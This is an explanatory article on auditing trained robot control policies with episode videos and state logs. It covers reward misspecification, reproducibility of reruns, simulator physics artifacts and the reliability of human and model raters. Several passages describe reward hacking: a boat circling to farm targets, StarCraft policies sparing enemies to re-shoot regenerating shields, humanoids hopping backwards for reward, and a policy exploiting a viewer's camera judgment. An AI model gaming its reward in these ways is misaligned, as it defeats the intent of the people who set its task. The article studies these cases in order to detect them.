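# Auditing Reinforcement Learning Policies with Behaviour Videos and State Time Series

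## Why people check a trained policy by looking at what it does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After the program acts, it receives a number that grades the result, and over many attempts it comes to favour actions that bring higher numbers. The rule it learns, which maps what it observes to the action it takes, is called a policy. Today a policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell what it does by reading the network's weights. So before relying on a policy to control a robot, people need to find out how it behaves. A common way is to run it several times, filming each run and logging quantities such as speed and height, and then judge from the videos and plots whether it does its task.

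One example helps to show why the grade that training produces for every run isn't enough to check a policy.

### One walking robot

Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, set 27 tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. One of the simplest is the walk task: move forward at about 1 metre per second without falling over. The robot is a model of the Unitree H1, a full-size commercial humanoid, with two dexterous hands attached. Its state, meaning the description of its situation at one instant, consists of 151 numbers: joint positions and velocities, 51 for the body and 50 for each hand. Its action is a list of 61 numbers, mostly target positions for joints, and the policy issues a new list 50 times a second. (Where a policy has access to only part of the state, Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, follows the field in calling that part an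 observation.)

An episode, or rollout, is one run of the policy from start to finish. In the walk task, the robot starts upright, with a little random noise in its joint positions. The episode ends after 1,000 steps (20 seconds), or as soon as the pelvis drops below 20 centimetres. The trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode.

At every step the simulator also computes a reward. For walking it is a product of four factors:

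reward = head height × uprightness × low effort × forward speed

The head height factor reaches its full value when the head is at least 1.65 metres up, the uprightness factor when the torso is close to vertical, and the speed factor at 1 metre per second. Below these thresholds, each factor shrinks. The effort factor never falls below 0.8, so it matters much less than the others. A perfect step gets a reward of 1. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so a perfect episode has a return of 1,000. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) writes this as maximising E[r(π, ξ)], where π is the policy, ξ is the randomness in the starting state and the simulator, and r is the return of one episode.

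A test environment may also have a benchmark score, which is a scripted measure of performance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that design reward functions by trial and error, scores walking as mean forward speed divided by the target of 1 metre per second, capped at 1.

### The reward is a stand-in

That product has no term for the legs. Its designer wanted walking, and used height, posture and speed because a simulator can compute them and a walking robot scores well on all three. But other behaviours also score well on them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 learned policies on the walk task and a companion crawl task. Nine earned more than 75% of the environment's built-in reward, and the people who rated the footage judged all nine unnatural.

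That could have been a quirk of how training searches for solutions. To check, the team scripted two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards, the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable reward. The crawl formula makes this less surprising. With Sferrazza and colleagues' weights, a robot that holds the right posture inside the tunnel with little effort can earn 0.6 of a possible 1 at every step without advancing. Switching to the benchmark score for walking doesn't solve the problem, because mean speed doesn't measure gait either.

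People who train humanoids have known for years that a policy can earn a high return and still move badly. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) used a reward mostly proportional to forward velocity and reported "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), policies trained with the baseline reward reached slightly higher returns than policies trained with certain extra guiding terms. On inspection, however, the baseline policies tended to walk with their legs turned inward, which seemed to hurt them in fast turns.

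The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a policy trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The team assumed that this score would reflect racing well enough. The trained policy steered the boat into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing each pass to their reappearance. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track, but the policy still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

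This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the stated reward without doing what the designer intended. The learning algorithm had not malfunctioned. The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for targets were a shaping reward, a reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and that they made going in circles the optimal policy.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In one, the reward is flawed, as with the boat. The paper includes a similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II, where policies earned reward for damaging enemy shields that grow back. The policies learned to spare the enemy, wait for the shields to recover and shoot them again. In the other kind, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has a bug or a missing constraint that the policy exploits. Fixing the first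 kind means rewriting the reward, while fixing the second means correcting the environment.

On score alone, the circling boat would have ranked above human players, but a few seconds of video are enough to see that it isn't racing. Some hacks are harder to spot than this one, in which the boat was also on fire.

### What an average hides

Even a reward that matched the designer's intention perfectly would leave a problem, because a mean return runs together episodes that a person would want to keep apart. Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, a simpler two-legged robot from a library of test environments, makes the arithmetic easy. At each step the robot earns 1 for staying up, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a control cost of at most 0.006. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds. Leaving out the control cost, three quite different policies come out equal:

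| What the robot does | Return per episode | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Walks at 1 m/s to the end in half its episodes, stands still in the rest | 2,000 or 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Walks at 1 m/s and falls after 6 seconds, every time | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Shuffles at 0.5 m/s to the end, every time | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Listing the return for each episode would reveal the robot that sometimes stands still, but it would not distinguish the one that falls from the one that shuffles.

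Success rates on real robots have the same weakness. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two policies that fold a T-shirt with a pair of robot arms. (The policies had learned from human demonstrations instead of a reward, but the weakness is the same either way.) The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting conditions and mostly failed from another. If one policy had happened to face mainly easy starts and the other mainly hard ones, their success rates could have differed greatly because of the starts alone.

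Matching returns also don't make two policies interchangeable. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained groups of eight networks independently on small control problems and compared their choices in fresh states. The policies picked the same action 51.4% of the time, a rate indistinguishable from chance. However, the policies' returns were not all equal, and two policies can disagree at many single instants but still look much the same over a whole episode. The result is therefore a good reason to look at behaviour directly, but weaker evidence that a viewer would see a difference.

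A high return can also be fragile. Mania and colleagues observed that perturbing the weights of a high-scoring humanoid policy can make the robot fall early. A team that inspects one saved version of a policy and then deploys a slightly later one has not checked the behaviour of the policy it deployed.

### Three questions for the auditor

Someone watching the footage may want to know whether the robot completed the task, whether it did so acceptably, or how often it behaves this way.

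People can watch the same behaviour and disagree about whether it succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall three of their own team watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. After pouring the ice, the robot hesitated, moved the cup about above the table for a few seconds, put it down and tipped it over. Two of the three called the episode a failure and the third called it a success, because they had not agreed on whether the cup was part of the task. An effective remedy is to write down beforehand that the robot must pour out all the ice and return the cup to the table without tipping it over.

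*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* separates completion, how fully the behaviour achieves the objective, from naturalness, how closely it matches the way the viewer expected the robot to act. A robot arm that holds a cube at the right height for the required two seconds but jerks throughout might get five out of five for completion and two for naturalness. Naturalness is only one part of whether a behaviour is acceptable. An ugly gait may be good enough for some jobs, and a robot can press too hard on an object even when it moves gracefully.

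A single episode cannot show how often a policy fails. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) point out in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that when the environment involves chance, the same policy may succeed or fail on any one trajectory. A clear video of a robot falling proves that it can fall, but finding out whether it falls once in three runs or once in three thousand requires counting falls over many runs.

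### The audit, step by step

1. Record. The auditor runs the policy for many episodes and saves a video and a log of states for each. This step answers none of the questions by itself, but it limits every answer that follows, since nobody can later inspect a contact force that the log left out or a foot that the camera missed.

2. Select. There are usually more episodes than anyone has time to watch, so the auditor picks some: at random, by return, or from groups of similar episodes. The choice bears on frequency. Five films of the five best runs can show that the policy is able to walk, and give no estimate of how often it does.

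3. Watch. The video is the main evidence on completion, and on acceptability so far as the eye can judge it. Backward hopping and circling boats come to light here.

4. Read the signals. The state time series gives the logged value of each measured quantity at every step. It bears on completion when the task contains a number, such as 1 metre per second, and on acceptability when the harm would not show in a picture.

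5. Give a verdict. The auditor now answers the completion and acceptability questions for each episode, against the written criteria. Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise that whoever designed the behaviour should write the criteria and somebody else should apply them, because a second person finds the ambiguities. They also recommend scoring the parts of a task. One of their pancake-serving policies succeeded overall in only 4 of 23 runs, yet flipped the pancake in all 23, so its trouble lay entirely in what came after.

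6. Generalise. From verdicts on some episodes, the auditor infers how often the policy would pass. This is the answer on frequency, and it holds for the conditions of the recording. One of the shirt-folding policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of its starting conditions. After a reorganisation of the laboratory it went back to the same four and failed 8 times out of 8.

### Behaviour and what produces it

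All of these checks treat the policy as a black box. The auditor sees states and actions, but not the computation that led from one to the other, and even a better record would not show it. Liu distinguishes the fidelity of a log from an explanation of the decisions in it. Replaying the recorded actions can confirm that the log is accurate without explaining why the policy chose them.

Gross and colleagues show how wide that gap can be. They trained several networks on the same set of expert decisions, then used a formal verification tool to work out every relevant state each network could reach and the probability of every transition. Some of the networks took the same action in every state they could reach, so nobody could use a video or log from that environment, however long, to tell them apart. Yet when the researchers ranked the inputs by how sensitive each network was to them, the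 rankings differed. Those differences can matter once the environment changes. Combining the networks could then do better than relying on a single one, which would be impossible if they all still behaved identically.

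## Recording an episode as video and as a log of states

In an audit, the video and the state log have to describe the same episode. Otherwise the auditor may explain a fall in the video with contact forces from a run in which the robot stayed up. That sounds easy to guarantee, but rendering images slows a simulator down, so some teams score a policy without video and film it afterwards in a second run, which can go differently. (Most of the policies in the studies below learned from human demonstrations, some with reinforcement learning on top, but recording works the same way for all of them.)

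### Physics steps, actions and frames

A simulator advances time in physics steps of a few milliseconds. The policy acts less often, and a video typically has one frame per action. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, runs at 20 actions per second by default, according to *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), so one action lasts 50 milliseconds. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives LIBERO's physics step as 2 milliseconds, so a video with one frame per action has 25 physics steps between frames.

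The policy may observe the scene even less often, because many robot policies plan a batch of actions from a single observation and carry out the whole batch before observing again. *RoboScope Kit* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) profiled a policy that plans 16 actions at a time. The evaluation software rendered the cameras at every action, so the policy used only one in every 16 images. If a cup slips sideways just after such a policy receives an image, the arm keeps reaching for the old spot until the batch runs out. The log should mark which frames the policy received, because a viewer who sees every frame may think the policy failed to recognise the cup.

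Each frame also needs the number of the physics step it shows, so that a viewer who pauses the video can find the matching row of the log. Without that number, the video and log can become misaligned. In *MiniWAM* (2026), a paper on policies that predict what comes next as well as how to act, every LIBERO episode begins with 30 idle actions while the objects settle. A video that includes them would run 1.5 seconds behind a log that starts at the policy's first action. Timing also goes wrong if software captures 20 frames per second but saves them in a file that plays at 30, which makes a robot walking at 1 metre per second appear to walk at 1.5. On a physical robot, cameras and joint sensors often run on separate clocks, so someone has to stamp both recordings with a common time.

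### What fixes an episode

To run an episode again, a team needs the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy's weights), the same starting state and the same random numbers. A program generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. The team may need to set several seeds. In *MiniWAM*, trial i loads the i-th saved starting state and gives the seed 42 + i to Python, two of its numerical libraries and the environment.

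The policy gets that seed as well, because it uses random noise to sample its actions and so can act differently in two identical situations. A deterministic policy always returns the same action for the same input. Many reinforcement learning policies can run either way. They sample during training to explore, and developers often switch the sampling off for tests. The record has to include which mode was used, because the same policy can behave quite differently in each.

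Saving the complete starting state is safer than relying on a seed to regenerate it, because the scene may vary even with every seed set. Zhou and colleagues found that the software underneath LIBERO places fixtures with a random generator that the seed doesn't control, so they had to save the positions and restore them.

### Why a film made later may differ

Sampling is the simplest reason an episode's outcome can change when it is rerun. Wu and colleagues ran the same 500 LIBERO episodes repeatedly on several evaluation systems. One system samples the policy's actions, and any two launches of it agreed on the outcomes of only 86% to 88% of episodes. The official evaluator gave the same outcomes every time. The two systems' average success rates were 90.3% and 90.2%, so someone comparing only averages would miss that about one episode in eight had changed from success to failure or back.

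Fixing the random numbers doesn't always make an episode repeatable, because computers round. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and different processors may use different orders. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) traced a tiny numerical difference through one LIBERO episode. They kept the checkpoint, seed, starting state and type of graphics card the same and changed only the main processor. The simulator's state differed minutely after the first step, but the camera images stayed identical until step 54. At step 58 the policy, now receiving slightly different images, chose a different action, and at step 88 the rewards diverged. Contact between a bowl and the table caused much of the growth in the difference.

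Repeats on the same machine were identical, and one benchmark also gave identical results on a different processor in all 50 sequences compared. Exact repetition is therefore possible, but a team has to test for it on its own equipment.

Graphics cards cause similar problems. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) reports that a simulator's images differ between card models, and that changing the card can shift a checkpoint's success rate by several points on one humanoid benchmark. In *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026), a borderline episode succeeds on one generation of card and fails on another. Results may also vary on a single card if it runs many simulations at once. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rolled a simulated steel ball into a stack of 27 cubes in 16 parallel copies of the same scene. They found significant variation between copies and between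 runs, even though all had started identically.

The images themselves are occasionally faulty. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) describes a bug in a common simulation package that, in 20 of 3,600 episodes, corrupted every frame from some point onwards. A policy that acts from camera images would be acting on the corrupted frames, so a clean video made later would not show why it behaved as it did.

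In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report how often episodes filmed after scoring matched the scored ones. They trained networks that adjust the actions of an existing robot policy and scored them without video, then reran the same checkpoints from the same starting states with filming on. Of 389 filmed replays, 314 (81%) ended in the same success or failure as the scored episode, but only 178 (46%) also had the same length. Even equal length is weak evidence that the robot moved in the same way, because a LIBERO episode that never succeeds runs to its step limit, so two quite different failures can be equally long.

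The 81% match rate is probably lower than a random set of episodes would give. One group of 125 replays compared full-size and reduced corrections, and the team chose its starting states because the full correction had turned a success into a failure from those states. Such episodes could likely have ended either way. In that group 88 outcomes matched (70%), compared with 226 of the other 264 (86%). Even among those 264, about one video in seven showed the wrong outcome.

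Huang and colleagues published only clips in which every replay had the same outcome as the scored episode, and they took all their numbers from the scored runs. That rule is sensible for illustration, but an auditor who wants to know how a robot failed needs more than a matching outcome, since a robot can drop a cup in many ways. The clips also show several policies side by side. A panel that ends early holds its last frame, which a viewer could mistake for a robot standing still.

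In a separate speed test, the same team replayed recorded commands in the simulator instead of rerunning the policy. The simulator's states and rewards matched whether the cameras rendered at every action or once per batch. The test covered only two tasks, but it suggests that the mismatched videos came from rerunning the policy rather than switching on the camera.

A run on a physical robot cannot be repeated exactly, so the team has to film the scored run itself. Kress-Gazit and colleagues consider it impossible to recreate identical conditions, and recommend laying an image of the earlier scene over the live camera view to put objects back in place. This reduces the variation but does not remove it. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that the same checkpoint on a low-cost arm got different scores in repeated runs from the same ten placements.

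### An object thrown between two frames

Even a video of the right episode can miss the event that decided its outcome. Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard, a recording tool that attaches to existing robot benchmarks. Their main example comes from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. After a policy called LingBot-VA places a can in a basket and lets go, the can is drifting at 0.2 metres per second. One 4-millisecond physics step later, it is moving at 22 metres per second, roughly the speed it would reach by falling 25 metres, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out of the basket and the benchmark records a failure.

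The video shows the can in the basket and then in flight. At 20 frames per second, the can travels more than a metre between frames. Capturing every physics step would take 250 frames per second, and even that video would not show the cause, which was an error in the physics engine's arithmetic. The engine, PhysX, calculated that part of the can was 27.5 millimetres inside the basket wall, when the two were 21 millimetres apart. It then pushed the can and the wall apart within a single step. Zhou and colleagues traced the error to a fixed threshold in the collision code, which mishandles small pieces of thin walls.

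To find such events, SimuGuard runs its own code before and after every physics step. Before the step, it stores the commands to the robot's joints and any changes the benchmark's code has made to the scene since the last step. After the step, it stores the position and velocity of every body, and the impulse and depth of overlap for each contact. In a check on RoboTwin, all 59 object trajectories were identical with the tool on and off, so recording had not affected the simulation. Recording takes between 7.5 and 11.6 milliseconds for each 4-millisecond step on RoboTwin. The logs are small, at 659 bytes per step, or about 20 megabytes per minute of simulated time in LIBERO.

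A detection rule then searches the log for objects that move faster than the robot or gravity can account for. An event has to pass three tests:

1. The object touched another body within the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 metres per second, and changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step. (Gravity alone adds about 0.04 in that time.) Within 240 milliseconds it must also travel at least 4 centimetres, and either fly free for 16 milliseconds or stay in violent contact with its container.
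2. Its peak speed over the next tenth of a second is more than 1.5 times √(2gΔz), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and Δz is the height the object dropped before that peak. This removes ordinary falls. After a drop of 20 centimetres, the object would need to exceed about 3 metres per second.
3. Its peak speed is at least 1.5 times that of any body that touched both it and the robot just beforehand. This removes cases such as bread riding in a basket that the robot shoves across the floor.

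Zhou and colleagues call an event that passes all three a contact artifact. To find out whether an artifact determined the outcome, they replay the episode exactly. SimuGuard rebuilds the scene and applies the stored joint commands from the first physics step, without running the policy, so sampling cannot change the actions. The replay can't start partway through the episode, because PhysX does not fully restore a saved state once bodies are touching, and the motion then drifts by millimetres or centimetres.

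Small omissions can also spoil a replay. RoboTwin's success check uses how far the policy had commanded the gripper to open. Only 7 of 12 outcomes matched when the replay left this value out, but all 12 matched when it was included. In the full checks, all 96 RoboTwin failures and all 400 LIBERO episodes matched the recording to the last bit, as did 25 RoboTwin episodes replayed on a different machine.

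The team could then change one setting while keeping everything before the artifact the same. They looked most closely at five tasks in which the robot places an object in a thin-walled container. LingBot-VA failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of its 146 failures did.

When the team limited how fast the engine could push the object away, for 0.3 seconds around the artifact, only 21 of the 40 failures became successes. Another 19 episodes with an artifact had counted as successes, in some cases perhaps because the can landed back in the basket, and 10 of those now failed. The success rate on the five tasks rose from 83.1% to 87.3%. Fixing the threshold and rerunning the policy had a larger effect, raising successes from 89 to 98 in 100 episodes. The problem also depends heavily on the engine. In LIBERO, which runs on a different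 engine, MuJoCo, only 2 of 400 episodes contained an artifact while the policy was acting.

### What people saw in the clips

Zhou and colleagues also asked five robotics engineers to judge 60 short clips from the can task. Forty centred on events that SimuGuard had detected. The other 20, chosen to be difficult, showed either fast motion from episodes without a detected event or moments that the detector had flagged but not confirmed. The engineers first rated the clips alone, without knowing where each came from, and then settled disagreements by discussion. They found physically implausible motion in 37 of the 40 event clips and in none of the other 20. In 38 of the event clips, they thought the robot had been acting sensibly until the event.

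For six other tasks, the raters watched 60 complete videos, again without being told the outcome, and decided whether the robot had completed the task. Their answers matched the benchmark's for 59 of the 60 videos. So people could recognise a finished task, and an absurd event, from video alone. The raters agreed on their answers after discussion, so the result doesn't measure how often a single viewer would be right. All six tasks also come from one benchmark.

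The detector was much less reliable on benchmarks other than RoboTwin. One member of the team watched 400 episodes from two other benchmarks, and only 26% and 30% of the flagged episodes contained a real artifact. Among 200 unflagged episodes, the viewer found one artifact that the rule had missed, a remote control stuck to an open gripper. The rule flags sudden speed, and a stuck object may not move suddenly. The problem was obvious on video, and the team then wrote a second rule to search the logs for objects that follow an open gripper.

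### What each record leaves out

Besides speed, video can lose information about contact, force and depth. A hand can hide where its fingers touch an object, and a firm grip on a rigid cup looks the same as a crushing one. With a single camera, a gripper in front of a cup can look like a gripper around it, and a policy can learn to exploit this if its reward depends on the viewer's judgment.

A log contains only what somebody measured. In the T-shirt task of Kress-Gazit and colleagues, joint angles alone could not have shown whether the shirt was folded. For another task, they derived a signal from a sensor on the end of a robot arm to show when the arm made contact while pushing a bowl. A written requirement about contact can be checked only if the log includes such a signal. Sampling rate also matters, because a log with one row per action would miss the launch of the can, just as the video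 does.

A simulator's log can also be wrong, as it was when it recorded the false overlap of 27.5 millimetres between the can and the basket. Zhou and colleagues exposed that error by comparing the reported overlap with the positions of the two objects one step earlier. They could not have made this check if the log had held only contact depths. In one LIBERO episode, they also found a reported contact 243 millimetres deep between a mug and part of a microwave, while the engine's own distance measurement gave 1.4 millimetres.

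### The minimum record

For a policy in simulation, an auditor should ask for at least the following:

- the checkpoint, the versions of the code and simulator, and the processor and graphics card, all of which Jiang and colleagues want teams to release
- the complete starting state, every seed, and whether the policy sampled its actions
- the joint commands at every physics step, and anything other code changed between steps
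- positions, velocities and contacts at every physics step, with units
- a video of the scored episode, with the camera's position, the frame rate, the physics step shown in each frame, and a mark on the frames that the policy received
- the outcome of every episode, including any that the team discarded or reran, and the code that decided success

If storage is short, the starting state and the commands are the most important to keep, because an exact replay can regenerate the rest, including views from angles that nobody filmed at the time. Video of the replay can stand in for the original if the replay's states match the stored log at every step. If only some of the states survive, the auditor can compare those, but showing that both runs succeeded or both failed is not enough.

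A team cannot regenerate a physical robot's run afterwards, so it should film the scored run from at least two sides, timestamp the frames and sensor readings with the same clock, and keep a photograph of the starting scene. It also has to decide before the run which forces and distances to measure.

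## What a viewer can and cannot judge from the video

Even when a video is faithful, a viewer can misjudge whether the robot did its task, and some tasks are much harder to judge than others. People can usually see whether a drawer is open, but they are much worse at seeing whether a toothbrush is touching teeth.

The most direct evidence comes from a human study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. Two people rated 257 clips of learned policies on 22 simulated tasks, and the team compared the ratings with the environments' own scores. Each score came from the filmed episode, so the disagreements can't be due to a mismatch between the video and the scored run.

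### Collecting the ratings

The study's procedure is a reasonable model for an audit. Raters saw a description of the task with each clip. Without one, a viewer has to guess what the robot was supposed to do, and may well guess something close to what it did. The interface hid which training method had produced the policy, so raters could not favour a method they liked. It also mixed the tasks and showed the clips in random order. A viewer who sees twenty bad walks in a row may start to mark generously, and shuffling at least spreads that leniency over all the policies.

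The raters scored each clip for completion and naturalness on separate five-point scales, and rated their confidence in each score on a three-point scale. They scored clips from Gym MuJoCo, a set of simple simulated bodies, for completion only. With a single scale, some viewers would take marks off for an ugly gait and others wouldn't, and nobody could separate the two judgements afterwards.

Raters could also flag a clip as unjudgeable. They did so 13 times, and the team excluded those records. Without this option, viewers have to guess, and a guess looks the same as a considered mark in the data. Flags can also reveal bad recordings. During the project, people reviewing the clips found camera angles that hid the outcome of the task, so the team rendered the videos again. A vision-language model, which takes images or video frames with text and answers in text, had already scored the original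 clips. The team also found some inaccurate task descriptions.

To measure consistency, the interface showed 18 clips a second time without warning. The two raters also overlapped on only about two dozen clips, so for roughly nine clips in ten, the human rating is one person's opinion. An audit with important consequences should have more overlap.

It would also be worth using outside raters. Both raters in the study were authors of the paper, so they knew its purpose and were more familiar with the tasks than most people would be. They could pause a clip but not rewind it. The clips looped, which encouraged repeated viewing, but a rater who wanted another look at a half-second contact had to wait for the clip to repeat. An auditor looking for brief events should be able to step back one frame at a time.

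### Where ratings and scores part ways

The team used Spearman's rank correlation to compare completion ratings with scores. The correlation is 1 when two measures put the clips in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. A rater's overall generosity does not affect it. Scores and ratings in this table both run from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Mean score | Mean completion rating | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
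|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax (care robot) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench (walk, crawl) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| All | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.76 |

The raters' overall mean is almost identical to the mean score, but only because they marked well above the score on Assistax and well below it on HumanoidBench. The intervals for the correlations are also wide. With only five tasks, the true correlation on Assistax could be almost anywhere from zero to as high as Meta-World's. The HumanoidBench interval is probably too narrow, because with only two tasks the team had to resample clips instead of tasks.

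Meta-World's tasks include opening a drawer, closing a window and pushing a button, and their results stay in view. The five engineers who watched complete RoboTwin videos did better still, matching the benchmark on 59 of 60. Some of the remaining disagreement on Meta-World may come from its definition of success, which requires the robot to meet the condition on only one step. A peg that goes into its hole and slides out again would count as a success, though a viewer might reasonably disagree.

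In Gym MuJoCo, the scores are physical quantities such as the distance a body travels. The team attributes the lower correlation to the difficulty of judging speed by eye. This is plausible, since a viewer can see that a one-legged hopper is moving forwards without knowing how many metres it covers. The scaling is also a problem, because a score of 1 is the best training method's average, and a rater looking at one clip cannot know how far that method's hopper got.

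In Assistax, a simulated robot helps a person with tasks such as eating, brushing teeth and scratching an itch. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* explains that the arm reaches the person and holds a plausible pose, but the camera is often too far away to show whether the tool is touching the target. The raters therefore probably missed some cases where it wasn't, and would have given good marks to a robot that never scratched the itch.

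The way the score is calculated may also contribute to the gap. The score is the fraction of steps on which the tool is at its target and a condition on contact force holds. A robot that takes half the episode to arrive and then scratches perfectly gets about 0.5, while a viewer could fairly give it full marks. The contact log would show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

A viewer can also miss excessive force, because a simulated patient may not flinch or bruise. One policy for the scratching task earned at least 75% of the environment's built-in reward, yet it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The paper cites a safety standard for robots that work alongside people and describes this force as enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect what patients prefer.

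On HumanoidBench, by contrast, the low correlation between the raters' marks and the score is due more to the reward than to the raters' judgement. For this comparison, the team scored each episode by its return under the built-in reward, divided by 700 and capped at 1, rather than by forward speed. As the scripted hopping policy showed, that reward can be high for motion that hardly anyone would call walking. The raters correctly gave such clips very low marks.

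It is also partly a statistical effect. The average rating is 0.10, so most clips must be rated at or near the bottom of the scale, which leaves few differences in rank to compare with the score. The paper groups HumanoidBench with Assistax as evidence that visual verification is unreliable, partly because forward speed is hard to judge in a poor gait. That seems too harsh on the viewers, who may well have misjudged the speed but could see that the robot was not walking.

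A low correlation between ratings and scores can't show which is wrong. To find out, an auditor needs a third measurement. For Assistax, that could be the contact force at every timestep. For the humanoid, it could be a record of when each foot touches the ground, since walking has a recognisable pattern of alternating steps.

### Agreement between raters

The repeated and shared clips give some idea of how much a rating depends on the rater. The last column is measured in steps on the five-point scale.

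| Comparison | Question | Pairs | Rank correlation | Same mark | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater, twice | Completion | 19 | 0.91 | 84% | 0.16 |
| Same rater, twice | Naturalness | 16 | 0.71 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Two raters | Completion | 24 | 0.83 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Two raters | Naturalness | 17 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.49 |

The two raters ranked the clips for completion in much the same order, but they gave the same score less than half the time. This hardly matters if a team only wants to rank policies. But a team that plans to pass every clip scoring four or more should write down what a four means before rating starts, because one rater may give a four where another gives a three.

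*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* concludes from the correlations that people find it harder to agree on naturalness than on completion. The other columns make this less clear, because the raters gave identical marks more often for naturalness, and their average gap was slightly smaller. Naturalness could have both closer marks and lower correlations if its marks were bunched together, since a one-step difference would then change a clip's rank a lot. Each rater was also less consistent with their own earlier marks on naturalness, which may explain some of the disagreement between raters. 17 pairs are too few to conclude much more.

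Agreement on naturalness also varied with the robot. On HumanoidBench, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73. They were highly confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax. A likely reason is that most people know what human walking looks like, but few have a firm idea of how a single robot arm should close a window.

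Naturalness ratings correlated strongly with completion ratings (rank correlation 0.83) and less strongly with the benchmark score (0.47). But of the 75 clips rated at least 0.75 for completion, 11 (15%) were rated 0.25 or less for naturalness, and these would have counted as successes if completion had been the only scale.

Researchers can also ask about naturalness by having viewers compare videos side by side. In *Demonstration-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning of Control Policies for Dexterous Human-Robot Interaction*, Christen, Stevšić and Hilliges (2019) trained a simulated robot hand to shake hands, clap hands and touch fingertips. Some policies received an extra reward for following recorded human motion. The team showed 116 people pairs of videos, each pairing a policy trained with the extra reward and one trained without it. Both videos began from the same starting position, and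 their left-right order was random. Viewers said which looked more natural and whether it looked much more natural, or answered that the two were the same.

For hand claps, 94% of viewers preferred the policy trained with an extra reward for imitating human motion, and 2% preferred the policy trained without it. For handshakes, 54% preferred the first policy and 31% the second, and for the fingertip touch, 54% saw no difference. The extra reward had not significantly changed the success rates, so viewers were responding to how the hand moved. But when the hand started far from any recorded position and moved jerkily as a result, 66% preferred the handshake from the policy trained without the extra reward.

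A comparison like this can pick up small differences that a five-point scale would miss. But an auditor can't use it to judge whether either policy is acceptable, because a viewer may have a real preference between two humanoids even when both are flailing.

### Confidence, and a model judge

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives little support for saving effort by sending a second viewer only the clips that raters were unsure about. Completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of 0.19 when the rater's confidence was high, 0.32 when it was medium and 0.27 when it was low. A team that rechecked only the low-confidence clips would skip the medium-confidence ones, which were no better. The paper tentatively suggests rechecking every clip that the rater did not mark as high confidence, but the intervals overlap so much that even this is a weak recommendation.

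These figures also rely on the benchmark score as the correct answer. A rater who was certain that a hopping robot was not walking would be counted as confident and wrong if the benchmark score indicated otherwise, even if the rater was right.

The team made the same comparison for Claude Opus 5, a vision-language model from Anthropic. Human ratings differed from the score by about 0.23 whether the score was low, middling or high. The model did about as well as people on low-scoring clips and slightly better on middling ones, but its average difference rose to about 0.42 on high-scoring clips. Ratings can't go above 1, so the model presumably rated many good episodes too low.

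### When failures are rare

The team chose clips that covered a range of scores on each task, so the raters saw many failures. An auditor checking a nearly finished policy, however, may watch a hundred successes for every failure. In two decades of studies, mostly with X-ray images and simple search displays, psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the low-prevalence effect.

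In the experiments that began this line of work, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports these figures and lists replications with moving displays, baggage scans and medical images.

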